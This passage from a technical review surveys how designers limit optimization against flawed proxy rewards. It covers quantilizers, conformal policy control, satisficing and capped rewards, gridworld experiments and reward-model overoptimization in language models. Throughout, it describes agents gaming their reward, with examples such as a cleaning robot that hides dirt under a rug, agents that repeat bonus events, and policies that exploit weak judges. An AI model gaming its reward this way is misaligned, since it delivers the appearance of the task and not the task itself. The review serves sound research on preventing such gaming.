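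Mountain Car looks more like ordinary Goodharting. Proxy reward rose as *q* fell, but true reward was lower than under imitation. A car that stays on the right-hand slope can collect more proxy reward than one that quickly reaches the flag and ends the episode, so picking high-scoring episodes can favour slow ones. Cloning errors may also have contributed.

The quantilizer succeeded in Hopper because players who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the episodes with the highest proxy reward were good ones to imitate, even though maximizing the lean made the robot fall over. Whether a quantilizer beats imitation depends heavily on whether proxy reward correlates with true performance among the base policy's best-scoring episodes. Taylor's guarantee doesn't require this correlation.

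### Why quantilizers are hard to learn from samples

A small *q* leaves very little training data. At *q* = 0.01, about 38 episodes remain for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, since 38 episodes were enough for the best result, but four recorded games are very few for training a network to play pinball from the screen.

A robotics experiment shows the effect of discarding data when the ranking itself is sound. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compares cloning all recorded attempts at four tasks with cloning only those that scored best on the task itself, which leaves no faulty proxy to exploit. The filtered version had a lower average score in all six comparisons, although the variation within each result was too large for any single comparison to be convincing. On the hardest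 task, cloning the top half scored 0.723, against 0.818 for cloning everything.

The network also only approximates the episodes it learns from. In Hopper, players could push each of three joints forwards, backwards or not at all. Carey's networks predicted how likely each option was, and the agent then applied the average. If players in some position pushed a joint forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the agent would not push it at all, even though no player did that. Taylor's guarantee does not cover actions that the base policy never takes.

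Ranking whole episodes makes learning harder still. A high-scoring game of pinball can include careless moves, which the network learns along with the good ones, while skilful moves in low-scoring games are discarded. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) points out that this approach also loses whatever the discarded episodes could teach about how the environment works. Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* (2025), a project proposal for AI Safety Camp, notes that when outcomes depend partly on chance, selecting high-scoring episodes can teach an agent to take risks, because some of those episodes scored well only through luck.

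*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) filters individual actions instead of whole episodes. It estimates how much future reward each recorded action leads to, compares that with the estimates for other actions the base policy might take in the same state, and clones only the actions that rank in the top fraction. In three simulated robot tasks with medium-quality data, this did better than cloning the best whole episodes. On Hopper, for example, plain imitation scored 49.9, cloning the best episodes scored 57.5 and filtering actions scored 62.8.

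Those experiments rank actions by the true reward, so they show that filtering actions makes learning easier, but not that it prevents Goodharting. Filtering at each step also weakens the safety guarantee, because the increases in probability compound from step to step. Ranking whole episodes avoids this compounding but makes poorer use of the data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound in which the main error term grows roughly as 1/*q*^(3/2). Lowering *q* from 0.5 to 0.01 would multiply that term by about 350, although they expect the bound to be too pessimistic. In a small synthetic experiment, the best *q* depended on how much data was available. A designer can't find the best *q* by trial and error without measuring the true reward. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which ranks episodes by true reward, calls cloning the top fraction unrealistic as a practical method because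 finding the best fraction requires trying the resulting policies in the environment.

### Setting the limit from data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose the limit without trial and error. Like a quantilizer, the method restricts how much more likely an action can become than under a trusted policy. But it starts from an already optimized policy and uses records of past behaviour to decide how much of that optimization to allow.

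For a trusted policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, the method gives each action a weight equal to the smaller of π(*a*) and β × π₀(*a*), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. (Here β caps a ratio of probabilities and is not the coefficient of a KL penalty.) A very small β produces the trusted policy, and a very large one produces the optimized policy.

Because of the rescaling, an action can become more than β times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the protection depends on choosing β well. Suppose 0.1% of the trusted policy's choices are exploits, as in the earlier example, and the optimized policy picks exploits 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like the trusted policy. With β = 10, the clipped policy still picks exploits about half the time, 500 times as often as the trusted policy. β has to be about 0.1 to bring their share down to 1%, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer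 would give.

To choose β, the user first sets an acceptable rate of violations, α. The method then uses records of the trusted policy's behaviour, each marked with whether it violated the constraint. It gives more weight to actions that the clipped policy would take more often than the trusted policy would. The weighted share of violations estimates the clipped policy's violation rate. The method adds an allowance for the next, unseen case by counting it as a violation. Starting from the trusted policy, it raises β and stops before the total exceeds α.

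Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one record were replaced. This bound applies to an average over cases, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

Unlike a quantilizer, the method needs a way to recognize violations, so it suits known hazards, such as a proposed protein that can't be made. If nobody has realized that an exploit is harmful, it won't be recorded as a violation, and the calibration won't count it. A quantilizer still limits how often the agent uses such an exploit, though the quantilizer's designer has to guess *k*.

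In one experiment, an algorithm chose the data points for training a predictor on three datasets, with the violation rate limited to 20%. The violation rate stayed within the limit while the predictor's error fell, and in some cases the error ended up lower than without a limit.

In another experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a synthetic task modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a limit of 60% still allows most proposals to be infeasible. For stricter limits, the paper's main text reports that the objective continued to improve but puts no number on how much reward they cost. (A third experiment, on medical questions, tested a related method for filtering out false statements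 and did not restrict a policy.)

### Quantilizers for language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a true quantilizer at the scale of a language model. *Scalable Soft Optimization* proposed doing so with small models, but no results seem to have followed.

The method most similar to quantilizing steers language models away from unwanted text. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) generated continuations with GPT-2 large, an early language model, scored them with a commercial toxicity detector and sorted them into five equal groups by score. They trained the model to produce text from each group when given that group's marker. They then generated new text with the best group's marker, added it to the pool and repeated the process.

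A single round of this resembles a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2. But later rounds select from text that the improved model has written, so the fivefold cap no longer holds. Three rounds of keeping the top fifth could make an answer up to 125 times as likely as it was originally. Lu and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original.

Quark cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The same detector was used for both the training reward and this evaluation, so Goodharting can't be detected from these results. Human raters are a better guide to the true reward. On the same kind of prompt, they preferred each method on toxicity in 12% of comparisons. On story-writing prompts, they preferred Quark in 15% of comparisons and ordinary reinforcement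 learning in 8%.

A program can also quantilize a language model without any training. For example, it could draw 100 answers from the base policy, rank them by proxy reward and return one of the top ten at random. An answer with probability *p* appears 100*p* times on average in the draws, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the answer becomes at most ten times as likely. Taylor's guarantee therefore holds without any cloning error. However, this method needs 100 draws per answer, while best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit and needs only ten.

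## Does an agent that aims for "enough" avoid Goodharting?

A satisficer aims for a proxy reward that is good enough, so in principle it has no reason to keep optimizing into the region where the proxy fails. The experiments support this only in part. In language-model training, limiting the reward prevented large losses of quality when the limit was set at the right level. In two gridworld tasks, agents with a strictly bounded reward stopped learning the task once they could trigger that reward themselves.

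### Three designs with one name

Researchers use the word "satisficing" for a stopping rule, a capped reward and a set point.

A stopping rule ends the search for better actions once one of them is good enough. If *R* is the target and r̄(*a*) is the average reward observed so far from action *a*, the rule in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) is

choose the *a* with the highest r̄(*a*) if that average exceeds *R*; otherwise choose at random.

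A capped reward replaces the proxy reward *r* with min(*r*, *c*). The agent still maximizes its reward, but it gains nothing from raising *r* above *c*. Smooth versions level off gradually instead of abruptly.

With a set point, the agent gets more reward the closer it keeps some quantity *x* to a target θ. For example, the reward might be −(*x* − θ)², which penalizes overshooting as much as falling short by the same amount.

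The designs treat exploits differently. In the earlier example, ordinary actions have proxy rewards from 0 to 1, and the rare exploits have a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −10. An agent that samples actions from the base policy and keeps the first one with a proxy reward above 0.9 is roughly a 0.1-quantilizer, so it picks an exploit about 1% of the time. Under a cap of 0.9, the exploits and the best tenth of ordinary actions all earn the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With a set point of 0.9, an exploit earns −1.21, which is worse than any ordinary action. The set point penalizes exploits only because they overshoot it. An exploit that let the agent set its proxy reward to exactly 0.9 would earn as much as the best ordinary action.

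### The indifference objection

The standard objection is that a satisficer is indifferent among all policies that meet its threshold, including harmful ones. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent whose target is an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. The agent could meet that target by making ten paperclips in a workshop or by turning a city into paperclips.

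Armstrong argues that such an agent may even turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer does at least as well in expectation and the change may be simpler than any other plan. BruceyB, a commenter on the post, gave the example of an agent with a target of 9 paperclips that tosses a coin. It gets 8 paperclips if it loses and can choose between 9 and 10 if it wins. A satisficer would take the 9, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximizer would take the 10, which raises the expected total to 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer or by committing in advance to take the 10.

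Another commenter pointed out that the effect of a cap depends on whether it applies to the average or to each outcome. The agent in the post is satisfied when the average, E[*U*], reaches 9, so it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages 10. If the cap applies to each outcome before averaging, as in E[min(*U*, 9)], that gamble is almost worthless. Capping outcomes removes the incentive to take long shots, but the agent still has a reason to keep optimizing, because it can always make success a little more certain. Armstrong's example is an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has.

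A satisficer's behavior depends on how it breaks ties between actions that are good enough, and it can use a base policy to do so. In the running example, an agent with a KL penalty (β = 0.1) and no cap picks exploits more than 99% of the time, and its true reward averages about −9.95. Capping the proxy at 1 gives exploits the same proxy reward as the best ordinary action, and the average true reward is 0.79, as before. A cap of 1.5 is too loose, and the average is about −5.6.

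*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes a different tie-breaker. Its agents keep their expected total inside a target range and use separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that do so. This answers the objection for harms that the criteria cover, but harms that the designer left out still don't affect the agent's choice. The agent also needs a model of its environment to plan.

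### Satisficing bandits assume a correct reward

Much of the work on stopping rules uses bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes several such methods. SAT-UCB picks among the options whose average reward meets the target. If there are none, it explores with a standard rule that favours rarely tried options. Satisficing Thompson sampling similarly adapts a standard Bayesian method.

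Shinriki and colleagues analyse a rule that sets an option's value to (1 − ρ)*S* + ρr̄, where *S* is the target, r̄ is the option's average reward and ρ is its share of past trials. With a target of 0.8, an option that averaged 0.6 over 80% of the trials is worth 0.64, and one that averaged 0.5 over the other 20% is worth 0.74, so the agent tries the second again. If no option can reach the target, the agent never settles on one. In simulations, adjusting the target to the evidence reduced regret, which is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

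These experiments measure how quickly an agent finds a good option when it observes the true reward. They can't show whether satisficing prevents Goodharting, because Goodharting requires a proxy that differs from the true reward.

### A bounded reward that agents could trigger themselves

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a set point in two small gridworld tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent earns a task reward of up to 1 for succeeding, and less the longer it takes.

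The agents also received a "satiation" reward modelled on hunger. Each agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Every need started each episode at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. The matching event reduced it. The agent's total drive *D* was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its satiation reward at each step was the fall in drive,

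*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁.

Adding up these rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate terms and leaves *D*₀ − *D*_T, the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and drive can't be negative, so no policy can collect more than 0.75. An agent gains nothing by letting needs build up and then relieving them, because it loses as much reward during the build-up as it gets back from the relief. The limit also holds if later rewards count for less, as they did in training.

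Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. This doesn't affect the proof, since zero was always a possible value. But these agents could now satisfy their needs without going near the key or the door.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 20 random seeds per setting. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time over the last tenth of training. "Normalized" in the table means that PPO rescaled, within each batch of experience, its estimates of how good each action was.

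| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalized | Solved without reset action | Solved with reset action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The DoorKey totals are 71 of 80 without the reset action and 2 of 80 with it.

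A resettable satiation reward was also worse than no satiation reward. With normalization, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds, compared with 1 of 20 for agents that also had the resettable reward. If the base policy never solves the task, the recovered gain with the resettable reward is about 9%. Without the reset action, the satiation reward helped, and all 20 agents solved the task. In Metoyer's control runs, agents whose needs never grew back learned just as fast, which suggests that the benefit came from rewarding agents for picking up the key and opening the door.

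### Why the failure was in the learning

The agents would have earned more reward by solving the task. An episode that doesn't solve it earns at most 0.75, because it gets no task reward. Metoyer computed what successful agents could earn on 200 layouts of each task. Pressing reset once or twice and then solving the task earned at least 1.46 on every DoorKey layout and at least 1.56 on every KeyCorridor layout. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.69 to 0.72.

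The best policy therefore uses the reset action and still solves the task. In a simplified version of DoorKey, the reset action added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the best possible total, depending on how fast the needs grew.

The agents had not learned to press the button constantly either. They pressed it between 6% and 27% of the time, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. Their other choices were also close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

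Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts at random presses reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it probably collects nearly all the satiation reward available. After that, the agent mostly learns when to press from the satiation reward. The goal reward is large but rare, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may outweigh its effect on learning. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. Half the agents first reached the goal within about 27,000 of their two million training steps, and only one never reached it. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had partly learned the task before losing it.

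The agents didn't achieve a high proxy reward either, so the result isn't Goodharting by this report's definition. It shows a different weakness of bounded rewards. The proof covers what a perfect optimizer would do, but a real learner can end up doing something much worse.

Boundedness did prevent one kind of exploitation. When Metoyer replaced the satiation reward with a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door opening, all 20 unnormalized agents repeated these events, making about 297 pick-ups per episode. None did so with the satiation reward under the same training. With normalization, however, 18 of 20 agents repeated them when needs grew by 1/30 per step. At the still faster rate of 1/20, the agents that repeated these events had a negative average return.

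A large enough penalty for the reset action fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 seeds. With a penalty of 0.1, they solved it in all 20, although Metoyer had predicted only 3. The agents with the 0.1 penalty learned more slowly than agents without the action, averaging a 60% success rate over training instead of 90%. With a penalty of 1, the average was 82%.

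A penalty works only if the designer knows which behaviour to penalize. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a robot that could throw away dirt or hide it under a rug. Penalizing known exploits raised the final policy's true reward from 0 to 2 out of a possible 4. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because the robot also learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, performance fell back toward the unpenalized level when those demonstrations dropped out of the training data.

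Metoyer's results come from two tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO. Nobody has yet checked whether they depend on the setting that controls how random the agent's choices stay, which is an obvious one to vary because these policies were so random.

### Thresholds for reward models

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied satisficing to the language model GPT-2, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One part of the proxy reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity as a stand-in for the true reward.

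When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either part of the proxy alone, the true reward rose and then fell. They call the proxy score at the peak the "proxy point". Because the two parts are correlated, the best pair of scores differed from the two proxy points found separately. They estimated the best pair by fitting a surface to data from several runs.

They compared ordinary PPO with four ways of using these points as thresholds:

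- Maximize the proxy rewards, but keep each at or below its threshold.
- Penalize the squared distance from each threshold.
- Stay as close as possible to the base policy while reaching or exceeding each threshold.
- Stay as close as possible to the base policy while matching each threshold exactly.

The two methods that stayed close to the base policy did best. Of these, the one that matched the thresholds exactly was slightly better by the end of training, and it stayed more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long. The literal cap and the squared penalty both did worse. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the cap's result to unstable training. The comparison suggests that a threshold works better with a good tie-breaker, although the methods also differed in other ways, including how they weighted the two rewards.

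The method that matches each threshold adjusts those weights automatically. A proxy reward's weight rises when its score is below the threshold and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Once both scores are at their thresholds, the remaining pressure is toward the base policy.

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, the true reward rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they were 10% too high, the model pushed the proxy rewards past the point where they were useful, which lowered the true reward.

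The method's main drawback is that finding the thresholds requires measuring the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to find them, though they also used ten to choose the weights for ordinary PPO. They also tested a version that searches for the thresholds during a single run of twice the normal length. It performed well, but it still needed true-reward measurements, and the range of achievable thresholds was small enough that the search may have started close to a good answer.

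*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method with a learned reward model and found its threshold in the same way. To set a threshold that would prevent overoptimization, the researchers first had to overoptimize several models by training them without a KL penalty. They then compared the models' scores with those of a gold reward model and kept the most conservative threshold.

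### Rewards that level off

A saturating reward avoids the search for an exact threshold. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, first tried a simple cap, min(*r*, 5), and found that lower caps reduced Goodharting. They then proposed a smoother version called Preference as Reward (PAR):

training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r* − *r*_ref))),

where *r*_ref is the proxy reward of an answer from the base policy. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the base policy's.

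The curve is steepest when the two answers are equally good and flattens as the new one gets better than the reference. Raising the proxy reward from 0 to 2 points above the reference adds 0.38 to the training reward, but going from 4 to 6 adds only about 0.016. This makes the KL penalty much more effective. With Fu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.005, the gain from 4 to 6 would offset the penalty for about 3 nats of extra divergence under PAR, compared with 400 under the raw proxy reward.

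Fu and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each trained model's answers against the base policy's. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, since judges tend to favour long answers. MT-Bench is a separate test that uses two-turn conversations.

| Training reward | Win rate against base policy | MT-Bench score |
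|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw proxy | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, with an upper limit but no lower one | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw proxy made the model far worse than the base policy on both tests. PAR prevented this and produced a clear gain. Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed, probably because its ceiling rose with the running average of the proxy reward as that reward increased.

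PAR also prevented a collapse in three of four models trained on a different dataset. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with or without it. Two of the authors rated 200 answer pairs from one of the PAR runs and preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to the judge's 68.5%.

PAR did little to raise the peak win rate. Its main benefit was that the win rate stayed high for longer and fell much less from its peak, so stopping training at the wrong time did less harm. Nobody trained a model directly on the judge's preferences, so the recovered gain is unknown.

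Some of the damage that PAR prevented may not have been Goodharting. Large rewards make it harder for PPO's critic, a network that predicts future reward, to learn accurately. In a larger Gemma model trained on the raw proxy, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with the win rate, which suggests unstable training. PAR also helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic.

### Satisficing without further training

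*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies reward thresholds while a model writes its answer. The method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, subject to a KL penalty, and requires another, such as harmlessness, to reach a minimum. In a preliminary test, harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers scoring above −12 to be harmless. Raising the score past that point therefore seemed to offer little benefit.

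With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign beat a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two rewards by 22.3% on helpfulness. Its harmlessness score was lower but still met the required minimum. Making the threshold stricter raised harmlessness slightly at first, then had little further effect on it, while helpfulness fell.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* doesn't test whether this prevents Goodharting and leaves the question open. SITAlign puts no ceiling on the helpfulness reward, so a model could still exploit that reward. The harmlessness threshold of −12 also comes from answers that the model wrote before any optimization. Once the method selects for answers that score above the threshold, fewer than 90% of them may actually be harmless.

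## How far can a language model be optimized against a reward model before quality falls?

A limit on optimization works best when it stops the policy near the peak of its true reward. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of where that peak lies for language models. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the proxies described earlier, which were trained on 90,000 labels from the gold reward model, and scored the results with the gold model. They used either best-of-*n* or PPO without a KL penalty. In their tests, adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

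Averaged over many questions, gold reward rose smoothly, peaked and then fell under both methods. It was more erratic on single questions, such as a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge answer, which shows that the gold model makes mistakes too.

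### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method's average gold reward. They measured distance from the base policy as *d* = √KL, because KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. Gold reward starts at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. They fitted the formula's parameters, α and β, to the data, so this β is not a KL penalty coefficient.

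The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, which is zero at *d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β ln *d* − β, which is zero when ln *d* = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the heights of the peaks.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | *d*(α − β*d*) | *d*(α − β ln *d*) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
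| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.)

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*. The gain then peaks at one standard deviation when *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. Best-of-6 achieves 74% of that gain. Quality falls slowly past the peak: 1,000 draws still keep 95% of the peak gain, and 60,000 keep 66%. Quality would return to the base policy's level at about 24 million draws.

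For reinforcement learning, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.72, which is a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats.

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses only 5% of the peak gain in reinforcement learning and 9% in best-of-*n*. Stopping at twice the peak's KL divergence loses 8% and 17%. These percentages are the same for every α and β, so if the formulas hold, a designer who is unsure where the peak lies should err toward a lower KL divergence.

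Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Quality often rises and then falls as optimization increases, but not always. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer's true reward by the same amount, so it still ranks answers perfectly and optimizing it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some proxies for which best-of-*n* lowered gold reward from the start.

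### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, so the peak depended only on β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

Training the proxy on more data also raised gold reward and reduced Goodharting, though α and β changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones helped a lot. In the 2025 best-of-*n* experiments, there was likewise more Goodharting when the proxy was trained on less data or noisier labels.

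The timing of data collection may also matter. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training a new reward model on fresh comparisons at *k* evenly spaced points during optimization. If α and β stayed the same each time, gold reward at distance *d* would rise by β*d* ln *k*. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show the effect of a better proxy in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on medical questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak checker, the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the score was still rising when training ended.

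Accuracy on a fixed test set does not reliably predict which proxy will hold up best under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used their verdicts to train story-writing policies. A judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold model. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than those that did not, but the policies trained on their verdicts reached a lower peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons.

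These gold ratings are also flawed. In one of the settings where the judges that answered directly did better, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating was highest. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the story from the direct judges' policies in only 42.

### Do larger policies overoptimize sooner?

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less because it started out better.

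Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar result for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They had a panel of three stronger models check the criteria that the weak checker had newly marked as met. The share that the panel unanimously rejected began at about 39% for all three sizes and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

Raychev and colleagues found an exception when the judge reasoned first, with larger policies reaching their gold peak in fewer training steps. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130, the one with 4 billion at around step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of training. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured KL divergence instead of training steps, because a larger policy may move further at each step. But policy size can matter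 for a designer who stops after a fixed number of steps.

### Why KL can't compare methods

The KL divergence at which gold reward peaks is useful only for comparing runs of the same method. The same rise or fall in gold reward took far more KL divergence in reinforcement learning than in best-of-*n*. KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of *n* in best-of-*n*, and roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

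This is partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward. If training changes a model's choice between two equally good phrasings, the divergence rises but both scores stay the same. A small, targeted change can affect the scores a great deal while adding little divergence.

The proxy score is a better common scale than KL divergence, because the two methods' gold curves look much more alike when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score to match the gold reward of best-of-*n*, but its gold reward eventually peaks higher. A KL budget of 4 nats that is right for best-of-*n* may therefore be far too strict for reinforcement learning.

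### Training directly on preferences

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the formula derived earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula implies that an answer's reward is β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant, where β is the penalty coefficient. DPO treats β ln(π/π₀) as the reward and adjusts the policy until the answers people preferred have higher values than the ones they rejected.

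In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. Under all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

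Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d*, similar to their best-of-*n* curve, fitted about equally well. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Size probably matters more here because the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger proxy.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the training loss, which very different policies can minimize. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the only data is that one person prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy treats those two alike. The policy could give each a probability of one half, or give nearly all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has rated.

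Accuracy at predicting preferences is a poor guide to when quality starts to fall. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that DPO kept getting better at predicting preferences it hadn't trained on after its win rate against the base policy had begun to fall. In a comparison run that used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, the proxy reward and the win rate rose together throughout. Before its decline, however, DPO had a higher win rate than the reinforcement learning run at the same KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which both kinds of training overoptimized, but quality again fell more with training on a fixed dataset.

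### How the useful budget grows with data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule connecting the amount of preference data to the amount of safe optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

They derive this from a simplified model in which every answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction *p* of the answers is relevant. The base policy uses no information about the rewards, so it gets the average reward. The optimized policy also uses the results of the *M* comparisons. Two limits apply to its gain.

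The KL budget sets one limit on the gain. Picking the best of *e*ᴷ random answers uses at most *K* nats, and the best of *m* draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln *m*) above average, which suggests a gain of about σ√(2*K*). The proof that no policy can do better shows that the gain is at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive number *t*. This bound is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

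The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The data gives no information about other answers, so choosing one of them is no better than average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer in the data, for a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to these limits. With *M* comparisons, a designer can compare every pair among about √(2*M*) answers, rank them completely, and choose the highest-ranked relevant one. Because the logarithm of √*M* is half that of *M*, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when both the data and the budget are large.

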